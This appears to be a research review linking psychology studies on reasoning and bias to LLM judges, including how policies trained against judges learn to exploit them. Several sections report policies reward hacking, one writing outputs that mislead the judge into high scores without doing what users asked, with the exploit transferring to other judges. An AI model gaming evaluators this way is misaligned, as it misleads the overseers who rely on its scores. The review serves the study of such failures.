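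It is harder to say whether the jam result would replicate. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas* covers 145 findings from the journal that published the jam study, but not the study itself. A bolder claim from the same area is that people choose better after a distraction than after conscious thought. In one early study, 60% of people picked the best of four cars after a distraction, while 25%, the rate expected from guessing, did so after deliberating. Many researchers could not reproduce the effect, including Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they made the choice. So there's little reason to believe that thinking is harmful in general, but Wilson and Schooler made a narrower claim about putting reasons into words.

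Expertise may protect people from the distorting effect of giving reasons. According to the Mind Hacks blog post *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), giving reasons does not distort experts' feelings as it does other people's. Expert tasters have words for subtle differences, so the qualities they can describe are more likely to be the ones that matter.

### Misreporting the causes of a choice

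People can also be wrong about why they chose something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

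Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that they explain those judgments with general theories about what would plausibly cause them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that their review was selective and that participants may have been responding to hints about what the experimenters wanted. The second objection seems less worrying for the stocking study, since it's hard to see what would have hinted to shoppers that they should prefer the right-hand pair.

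The shoppers' choices and explanations closely resemble position bias in LLM judges and rationales that don't mention it. But the shoppers explained their choices after making them, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning first would have helped.

### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether people are overconfident because they neglect evidence against their answers. They used two measures:

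- Overconfidence = mean stated probability − share of answers correct
- Calibration score = Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − cₖ)² / N

Here nₖ is the number of answers given with probability pₖ, cₖ is the share of those that were right, and N is the total number of answers. A perfect calibration score is zero. Someone who always says 90% and is right 75% of the time is overconfident by 0.15 and has a calibration score of 0.0225.

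The first experiment used two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The 68 people in the analysis answered ten questions normally and ten more after listing every reason they could find for and against each option. Listing reasons reduced overconfidence from 0.091 to 0.028, because people were both less sure and right more often.

The second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. People chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. Each cell gives the result without reasons, then with them.

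| Reason written | Correct | Mean stated probability | Overconfidence | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the choice | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.098 → 0.094 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Against the choice | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.074 → 0.052 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.067 → 0.057 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Calibration scores improved by 0.006 both for people who wrote only reasons against their choice and for people who wrote one reason of each kind. *Reasons for Confidence* concludes that only reasons against the choice improved calibration, because only the first group's change was statistically significant. Since the two improvements were equal, this is weak evidence that adding a supporting reason cancels the benefit. Overconfidence also fell in all three groups, but none of those changes was significant. There is better evidence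 that writing only a supporting reason had almost no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of one.

People found it hard to produce reasons against their chosen answer. Of the 66 people asked for one, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis (including them didn't change the result). When people had to write one reason for and one against, the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason for. Even the people who had listed every reason in the first experiment paid little attention to the reasons against their answer. Their confidence correlated 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for it and −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it.

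Koriat and colleagues also tested whether the order mattered, which is the closest they came to studying reasoning before scoring. They had another 44 people give one reason for each option before choosing, and calibration did not improve. The researchers point out that these people could have silently chosen first. Similarly, asking an LLM judge for its reasoning before its verdict does not prevent it from settling on a verdict first.

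*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that later studies had difficulty replicating the 1980 results. Other psychologists had also argued that unusually tricky questions, or random error in how people report confidence, could produce overconfidence even when people neglect no evidence.

Sieck and colleagues suspect that people settle on the more familiar option and then build an explanation of why it is true. They had people judge each option as if it were the only one on offer, instead of asking them for reasons. Someone might then give one option an 80% chance of being true and the other 50%, and scaling these to add up to 100% reduces the favourite to 62%. In two experiments, judging the options separately lowered both confidence and overconfidence.

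### Considering the opposite

Telling people how to be fair reduces their bias more than just asking them to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, gave students with firm views on capital punishment two studies of whether it deters murder. People usually find the study that supports their side more convincing. The researchers told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite results.

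Asking people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than telling them to be fair did. The same happened in a second experiment, where people chose questions to find out whether someone had a particular personality. One likely reason is that people who are told to be fair think they already are, while considering the opposite gives them something specific to do. The FORRT atlas has no replication of this study either.

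The strategy also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that a suggested price influenced car experts less when they first listed arguments against it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, which suggests that the arguments offset the anchor's effect without removing it. Some caution is sensible because the atlas records a failed replication of a different anchoring paper that Mussweiler and Strack published the same year.

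### Answering to an audience

Most people give reasons because someone may ask for them. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on what happens when people expect to justify themselves, and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make them more self-critical. People need to know they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion. They also need to be unaware of what the audience thinks, or they can adopt its view. And they need to expect the audience to examine how they reached the decision, since people who answer only for the outcome have more reason to defend a choice they've already made.

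Even holding people accountable for their process may help less than this suggests. In later experiments, having to justify their method did not make people more accurate or change their strategy. It only made them less confident on the trials that required a justification.

Reinforcement learning for judges is mostly accountability for outcomes, since the usual reward depends only on the verdict.

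### Is reasoning for arguing?

In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) offer an explanation for much of this. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and assess their arguments, rather than to correct one's own beliefs in private. If so, people should be good at finding support for their own side, poor at finding faults in it, and much better at finding faults in someone else's. Groups whose members disagree should then reason better than individuals, as they often do on logic puzzles.

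Mercier and Sperber's theory of why reasoning evolved fits Koriat and colleagues' finding that people think of supporting reasons more easily than opposing ones. But Sieck and colleagues have a simpler explanation. If people search their memory with the familiar option in mind, they will mostly find facts that support it, whatever reasoning evolved to do. People also often correct themselves in private, for instance when they check a sum. Mercier and Sperber can allow for that, since they claim only that private correction isn't the main function of reasoning, but it makes their theory harder to test.

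The evolutionary part of the argument doesn't apply to language models, but the practical part might, because the human writing they learn from contains a lot of one-sided argument. The theory would then predict that a model finds faults in another model's reasoning more easily than in its own. In *Reasoning Jury*, models that discussed their verdicts found more defects than single judges, which is compatible with this prediction.

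### Lessons for LLM judges

#### Ask for reasons against the preferred answer

A judge could first state which answer it prefers, then make the best case against that answer, and then give its verdict. The human studies suggest this should work better than asking the judge for an explanation or telling it to be unbiased.

Looking for reasons against the preferred answer won't help on every task. Suppose a judge leans towards one answer by 1 in log-odds, and finding reasons against that answer reduces the lean by r. In maths, r might be 1.5 when the preferred answer is wrong, because there is an error to find, and 0.3 when it is right. The judge then reverses only its wrong verdicts. With two poems, the judge might find equally good objections to either, so that r is 1.5 whether or not it prefers the better poem. It then reverses every verdict, and a judge that was right more than half the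 time becomes less accurate.

The closest tests on LLM judges used weaker instructions. Wang, Lou and colleagues warned judges about particular biases or told them to reflect, which is closer to Lord and colleagues' plain instruction to be fair, and the results were erratic. A proper test would copy Koriat and colleagues' design by having the same judge write a reason for its choice, a reason against it, or one of each. It would also attach the biasing cue to the better answer half the time.

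#### Judge separate qualities first

In Wilson and Schooler's course study, students who evaluated every attribute chose worse than students who did not. Scoring accuracy, clarity and relevance before giving an overall score could cause a similar problem. A long rubric could give minor qualities too much weight and make two quite different answers come out nearly equal.

Researchers have partly tested this on models. Written criteria barely raised RM-R1's accuracy, while a detailed rubric helped a small Qwen 3 judge on safety questions. Neither result concerns bias. Sieck and colleagues' experiments better support a different kind of separation, judging each answer alone, as pointwise judges already do.

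#### Expect less where quality is a matter of taste

This lesson has the most support from research on models. Thinking made Qwen 3 4B's verdicts much more consistent in maths and code but hardly changed them in ordinary chat, where there's often no error to find. The jam study, by contrast, found that giving reasons made people's judgments of taste worse. A test for similar harm in models would compare their verdicts on stories or poems, with and without reasoning, against the preferences of many human readers.

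### Where the analogy breaks down

Training shapes a model's reasoning trace, and developers can reward the trace directly. People write a reason against their choice because someone asks them to, and they aren't then trained to give such reasons more or less often. If developers required a judge to write objections but rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge could learn to write weak objections and dismiss them. Koriat and colleagues' participants did something similar without training. But training could also make a useful habit permanent, which a single instruction rarely does for people.

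Models are also easier to study than people. Koriat and colleagues couldn't tell whether their subjects had silently chosen before writing their reasons, but researchers can make a model answer immediately and compare that answer with its later verdict. They can also run the judge again in the opposite order, without it having any memory of its first attempt.

The explanations for the jam result may not apply to LLM judges either. A student has to describe a taste that is already fading, while an LLM judge has both answers in its context the whole time. Part of the benefit in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment was that people became less sure of their answers. A judge that returns only "A" or "B" can't show a change in confidence, so tests of the method should record the judge's probabilities as well as its choices.

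## What happens when a model is trained against a reasoning judge?

A model trained against a reasoning judge can still learn to exploit it, and the exploits can work on other judges too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges with and without reasoning, using a larger model as the standard of quality. The two kinds of judge had looked almost equally good on a fixed test, but the larger model gave poor scores to the models trained with non-reasoning judges. It gave excellent scores to those trained with reasoning judges, though the strongest of these earned them with outputs that misled the larger model.

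### Why a fixed test can mislead

A benchmark tests a judge on answers collected in advance. In training, the judge scores only what the policy (the model being trained) writes, and the policy changes in response to the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can be misleading for this reason.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score for an answer y into three parts:

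score(y) = true quality(y) + B(y) + noise

B is the combined effect of the judge's biases. Reward hacking means that training raises B instead of true quality.

Training a policy against a judge can make the judge's rare errors common. Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's outputs has a feature that always causes the judge to err, and the judge is right about all the others. The judge's accuracy starts at 99.9%. If each training step multiplies the odds of the feature by 1.02, half the outputs have it after about 350 steps and 95% have it after 500. By then, the unchanged judge's accuracy on the policy's outputs is about 5%.

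True quality often improves before it gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the pattern with this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero when d reaches e (about 2.7) times that value.

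Earlier work found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) predict well how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several answers, but in training it also matters whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. One reason may be that picking answers selects much less strongly for whatever the judge favors. Choosing the best of 16 answers can make a one-in-1,000 feature at most 16 times as common, while training has no such limit.

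### Training judges to imitate a standard

Liu and colleagues, from Meta and Yale, used GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning effort as the standard. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the standard's reasoning traces as well as its scores, and then went through GRPO with this reward:

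r = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

Here s is the standard's score and ŝ is the judge's. A judge that is off by three points still receives a reward of 0.89, while an invalid score receives −1. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to produce well-formed outputs.

On 738 test examples, agreement with the standard was 87.8 for the 14B non-reasoning judge and 89.3 for the 8B reasoning judge, measured as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100 (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Before any training as a judge, the 14B model scored 41.7 without reasoning.

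The researchers then trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and the standard then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got close to the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The standard's scores rose at first and then fell, whatever the size of the judge, though a larger judge generally delayed the fall and led to a higher peak. For Llama and the 14B judge, Liu and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested prevented the fall.

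The policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got nearly full marks from their own judges, but this time their scores from the standard kept rising. Those scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to write outputs that persuade a judge to give high marks without doing what the user asked. It did this in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote the standard's prompt to target this strategy, but the standard still failed to detect it.

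The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a baseline model's on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, close to o3's 92.4% and above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the harder general prompts. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

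### Which parts of the judge's training mattered?

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the results differed. The table lists the judges by their agreement with the standard. "High scores" means high scores from the standard, including any won by deception.

| Judge | Agreement | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | High scores |
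| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no traces to imitate | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Between low and high effort |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning, no traces to imitate | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking |

(The paper gives exactly 85.99 for two different 8B judges, which may be a copying error.)

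A judge's agreement with the standard on the fixed test doesn't predict how well policies trained against it will do. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the standard less than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, but the policies trained against the 4B judge got far better scores from the standard.

Some judges learned to reason through GRPO alone, without seeing the standard's reasoning traces. For the 4B judge, this lowered agreement by less than a point, but policies trained against this judge hacked it much as they had hacked the non-reasoning judges. To avoid this, the judge had to learn the standard's reasoning, not just write out reasoning before the score.

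The standard wrote a rubric (a list of criteria) for each request, and a non-reasoning judge used it both in training and when scoring the policies. This judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still exploited it. Giving a judge the standard's criteria evidently doesn't replace training it to apply them as the standard does.

The researchers set the standard to low, medium or high reasoning effort and trained an 8B judge on each set of traces. The judges' own traces averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and agreement rose from 80 to 86 to 89. More effort also led to better scores from the standard. This is some evidence that longer reasoning helps, but the judges differed in accuracy as well as length, and the low-effort judge was trained on fewer examples (125,000 against about 164,000).

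**Size and fine-tuning.** Policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge reached a higher peak and hacked less severely than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart, but their scores from the standard still fell. A Qwen3 4B that reasoned but had no training as a judge soon gave its policies higher scores, while their scores from the standard improved little.

With pairwise judging, the reward for each output was the share of the policy's other outputs for the same prompt that the judge ranked below it. On the fixed test, the 8B judge was right 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 90.0% without. Training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores, so the experiment used only one policy, Llama, but the pattern was the same. With the reasoning judge, the policy again learned to deceive, and it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard-V2,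 where o3 scored 86.8%.

### Why exploits transfer

These results make more sense if we split B into weaknesses that the judge shares with the standard and weaknesses of its own:

- Judge's score = quality + shared weaknesses + judge's own weaknesses
- Standard's score = quality + shared weaknesses + standard's own weaknesses

When the policy exploits a weakness that only the judge has, the judge's score rises and the standard's falls, but both scores rise if the standard shares the weakness. A judge that imitates the standard closely has few weaknesses of its own, so the policy is more likely to exploit a shared one. This is how training against a stronger judge can produce exploits that work on other judges. A high score from the standard is therefore not good evidence that the judge is unbiased, because the two may have the same biases.

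Judges from different companies also share weaknesses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 4B answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without a reference, and train on the results. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% were right both before and after. Other judges, which had no role in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers:

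| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

If the three judges made their mistakes independently, they would all accept 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers after training. They actually all accepted 55%, so a panel gives less protection than the same number of independent judges would.

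Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Only telling it to recompute the answer left the share unchanged. When the training reward used the judge's committed answer, the problem did not develop. But the judge could solve about 93% of the questions, and the policy was much worse at them because Zhou had kept it from reasoning step by step. The method would offer less protection on questions that the judge can't solve.

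### Do better judges prevent exploitation?

Better judges reduce exploitation but don't end it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths against judges that answered yes or no immediately. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were exploited less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of policy and judge). But no combination raised the policy's accuracy by more than 4 points on average. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, which suggests that the judge limited that policy's improvement.

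The results also depended on the judge's model family. Wang measured the increase in the judge's false acceptance rate over training as a fraction of the largest increase possible, so 0 means the judge accepted wrong answers no more often than at the start and 1 means it accepted all of them. With the smaller policy, this fraction reached 0.37 for the Qwen2.5 7B judge, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 for OLMo 2 7B.

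*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Liu and colleagues used as their standard. Each judge decided which items on a rubric a policy's answers met. At each check, the researchers took the items the judge had newly credited since the previous one and calculated the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

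The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but the different types occurred in almost the same proportions. For example, both judges often credited a rubric item when the answer met only part of it. Even when the policy was trained against GPT-OSS-120B, frontier models judging without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's answers. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise. A judge can apply a rubric well and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important.

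Comparing GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons, with GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't, can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models differ in too many other ways. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that judges with similar accuracy on a fixed test differed in how well they worked during training, and that turning on reasoning helped one large judge and hurt another.

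### A study with the opposite result

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that judges without reasoning usually trained better story-writing models. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the verdicts of a Qwen3 32B model, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories and judged without reasoning. On a fixed test, judges that reasoned agreed with the 32B model more often than judges that didn't, at every size from 0.6B to 14B. But when policies were trained on the judges' choices between pairs of new stories, the judges without reasoning produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

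The average difference in peak rating was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the better policy would win about 67% of comparisons. Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One 4B thinking judge produced a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than after more training, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

Raychev and colleagues' results conflict less with Liu and colleagues' than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking judges with GRPO on verdicts alone, and Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed when trained only with GRPO. Raychev and colleagues had tried training a 4B judge to imitate reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, but its accuracy on the fixed test was only 64.7%, against 83.2% with GRPO. In both studies, the judges that did best worked most like the standard, which reasoned in one study and answered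 directly in the other, so each result may partly reflect that resemblance. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. When they had a different model compare stories from policies trained against the two kinds of judge, it preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

Neither study had people rate the outputs. In one setting of the story-writing study, the best policy trained against the answer-only judge got high ratings even though 94% of its stories began with the same line.

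### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a policy won't necessarily exploit the worst one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first from two numbers that can be measured before training:

exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of outputs per training step, p is how often the starting policy produces a certain kind of bad output, and a is how often the judge accepts it. Their product, the exposure, is the expected number of times per step that the policy is rewarded for that kind of output. With 256 outputs per step, a kind that the policy produces 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. A kind that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 50% of the time has an exposure of 5.1, so the policy should exploit it first.

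Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 main training runs with seven judges and 14 known kinds of empty or evasive answer to maths problems. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first weakness it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In six further runs, designed so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different first weaknesses, the prediction from exposure was correct every time.

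A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate, and policies exploited it in only one of three runs.

Hard problems make exploitation more likely because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight outputs for a prompt, each accepted output has this advantage:

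Â = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

The exploitable judges accepted around 20% of outputs on hard problems and 65% on easy ones, so an accepted output had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An accepted bad answer therefore counts for much more on a hard problem, where the policy rarely earns a reward without exploiting the judge. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

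The evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had to add the bad answers to its earlier training because it almost never produced them on its own. Exposure also predicts only which weakness the policy exploits first. In some runs, the policy later switched to exploiting another weakness, with answers that the judge accepted more often.

Most importantly, someone has to identify the weaknesses before anyone can measure them. The policies in Liu and colleagues' study took at least 700 steps to find their most effective strategy, so outputs sampled before training would probably have contained no examples of it.

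## How much of the difference comes from reasoning itself?

Reasoning itself probably accounts for less of the difference than the headline comparisons suggest, at least for position bias. Reasoning makes judges more accurate, and a judge that identifies the better answer more often will change its verdict less often when the answers swap places, even if it still picks the first answer whenever it cannot identify the better one. No study so far has cleanly separated this effect from a real weakening of the bias.

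### What else differs between the judges

A reasoning judge writes a longer trace than its comparator and uses more computing power. The two can also differ in their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), their later training data, the model they learned to imitate, and the settings that control how randomly they choose words. Researchers have mostly used four designs:

| | Thinking on or off | Sibling models | Distilled copy | Judges trained on the same labels |
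|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Qwen 3 4B in Jayarao and colleagues | R1 and V3 in Wang, Lou and colleagues | Llama 3.3 with and without R1's traces, in the same study | Qwen3 judges in Liu and colleagues |
| Weights | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Later training data | Same | Different | Extra for the reasoning model | Same scores, plus traces for the reasoning judge |
| Distillation source | Same | Some overlap | R1, for one model only | Same model, but only one judge learns its reasoning |
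| Sampling settings | Slightly different | Same | Same | Same |

Switching thinking on and off controls for more than the other comparisons do, but the sampling settings can still differ between the two modes. Jayarao and colleagues used the settings that Qwen's developers recommend, with a temperature of 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, and a wider pool of words to choose from in thinking mode. A lower temperature makes the output less random and a wider pool makes it more random, so the net effect is unclear. Randomness matters because even a judge with no position bias will contradict itself on 48% of repeats if it has a 60% chance of picking answer A each time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

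The mismatch is larger in *SLMJury*. Its non-thinking judges always choose the most likely next word, but the models that always think can't produce valid verdicts that way, so they sample at random. That randomness could hide an improvement in consistency. Models also don't always reason when thinking is turned on. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B often skipped its reasoning trace.

Sibling and distilled models are harder to compare because they often differ in skill even without a cue. In Wang, Lou and colleagues' maths tests, R1 started above 90% and V3 at 60% or below. Starting scores also varied between tests. The distilled Llama scored 37% in maths before the bandwagon cue was added and 57% before the authority cue, so a ten-point difference between two models' drops in accuracy means little.

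*The Long Road to the Same Answer* gives a rough idea of how much the design of the comparison matters, because it compared the same weights with and without reasoning for Claude and GPT-5.1, but compared sibling models for DeepSeek and Qwen. The reasoning version was more biased by about 0.03 for Claude, 0.056 for GPT-5.1, 0.026 for DeepSeek and 0.015 for Qwen, but none of these differences was reliable. Using the same weights evidently didn't reveal a benefit of reasoning that the sibling comparisons had missed, though the models were making managerial decisions rather than judging answers.

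### More accurate judges are more consistent

Suppose a judge decides 70% of pairs on merit and always gets those right. On the other 30%, it can't tell which answer is better and picks whichever comes first. Now suppose that reasoning lets it decide 90% of pairs on merit.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs decided on merit | 70% | 90% |
| Position consistency | 70% | 90% |
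| Accuracy, averaged over both orders | 85% | 95% |
| First answer chosen when unsure | 100% | 100% |

The judge looks much less biased, but its habit when unsure hasn't changed at all.

Real judges also get some pairs wrong in both orders. If p is accuracy averaged over the two orders and c is position consistency, the pairs divide up like this:

- Order-dependent = 1 − c
- Right in both orders = p − (1 − c)/2
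- Wrong in both orders = 1 − p − (1 − c)/2

The next table applies these formulas to Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge. Each cell gives the result without thinking, then with it. A pair counts as a failure unless the judge gets it right in both orders. The last two columns are estimates, because the accuracy figures come from the whole benchmark and the consistency figures come from a sample of 1,000 pairs.

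| Category | Accuracy | Position consistency | Wrong in both orders | Share of failures that depend on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% → 96.1% | 95.25% → 95.25% | 3% → 2% | 65% → 76% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% → 78.8% | 72.8% → 80.0% | 26% → 11% | 51% → 64% |
| Safety | 84.2% → 87.7% | 88.9% → 93.4% | 10% → 9% | 52% → 42% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% → 96.1% | 76.4% → 96.4% | 11% → 2% | 68% → 63% |

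In Chat, accuracy barely changed and consistency didn't change. In Reasoning (maths and code), both rose by about 20 points. Failures there fell from 35% of pairs to 6%, but with or without thinking, roughly two-thirds of them depended on the order of the answers. We would expect this if thinking made the judge unsure less often but didn't change its tendency to choose by order when it was unsure.

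Chat Hard, where accuracy rose much more than consistency, fits less well. Most of the gain came from pairs the judge had previously got wrong in both orders, so something other than order had misled it. Jayarao and colleagues say these pairs often involve trade-offs between correctness and style. Thinking may have reduced a bias towards style or just helped the judge find errors.

The results fit the accuracy explanation but don't prove it. Position bias was already low in chat without thinking, so the lack of change there is weak evidence. In maths and code, thinking could have directly reduced the bias toward the first answer, which would also have raised accuracy.

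A further test of the accuracy explanation would be whether position consistency also tends to fall in categories where thinking makes a judge less accurate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, switched thinking on and off in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Thinking improved accuracy mainly in maths and coding, while accuracy on safety and knowledge questions improved little and sometimes fell. They didn't measure position consistency.

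### Less bias can also raise accuracy

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, removed position bias without adding any reasoning. A language model normally processes text in one direction, so its representation of the second answer can draw on the first, but its representation of the first can't draw on the second. Their method, PINE, lets each answer's representation draw on the other answer. It also assigns the answers positions based on how much attention the model gives them, instead of on their order in the prompt. With both changes, the verdict can't depend on which answer came first. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points, and Llama 3 70B overtook GPT-4o.

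This can happen when a judge slightly favours the right answer but more strongly favours whichever answer comes first. It is then right in only one order, and removing the order preference makes it right in both. If it slightly favours the wrong answer instead, removing the order preference makes it wrong in both. Accuracy therefore rises only if these slight preferences are right more often than wrong.

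Reduced position bias can explain only part of the accuracy gain for Jayarao and colleagues' judge. Without thinking, about 24% of its verdicts in Reasoning depended on the order of the answers, and it was already right on those pairs half the time. Removing position bias could therefore have added at most 12 points to its accuracy. Thinking added 19, so at least 7 must have come from something else, such as finding errors it had missed in both orders.

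A judge using PINE can't favour an answer because of its position. If thinking raised that judge's accuracy as much as an ordinary judge's, reduced position bias couldn't account for much of the gain.

However, accuracy and bias don't always improve together. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, explaining first made Llama 3.1 8B better at ranking pairs from RewardBench but led to more extreme reversals when the answers swapped places.

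### Does less uncertainty count as less bias?

There is a good case for calling the second imaginary judge less biased. Under the definition used so far, a judge is biased if an irrelevant change shifts its verdicts, and swapping the answers shifts 30% of the first judge's verdicts but only 10% of the second's. Someone who runs a benchmark mostly cares about how many verdicts are wrong, and a judge that is swayed by answer order less often will produce fewer wrong ones.

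The argument that reasoning does not make judges less biased is that the bias returns whenever the task gets harder. If the improved judge is given a set of pairs and can decide only half of them on merit, its consistency falls from 90% to 50%. This is common in training, where judges often compare several outputs from the same model.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on its hard set of answers as on its easy set. It tested 13 models on six answers to each of 650 questions. The easy set's answers came from six models ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 changed their preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Human graders were inconsistent on about a third of complex comparisons, so some inconsistency may be unavoidable.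 A judge that picks at random between two equally good answers is also inconsistent without being biased, unlike one that always picks the first.

The similar finding by Shi and colleagues is weaker evidence because their measure of the quality gap partly depends on the judge's consistency. They calculated the gap from the judge's own verdicts and counted order-dependent pairs as ties. With two answers, this limits the gap to at most half the position consistency, so an inconsistent judge will always appear to be comparing similar answers. The easy and hard sets are better evidence because their gap depends on which models wrote the answers.

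The better measure depends on where the judge will be used. If the new pairs resemble the test pairs, the number of changed verdicts matters. If the new pairs could be much closer in quality, as in training, the judge's default when it can't tell the answers apart matters more, and researchers should report it separately.

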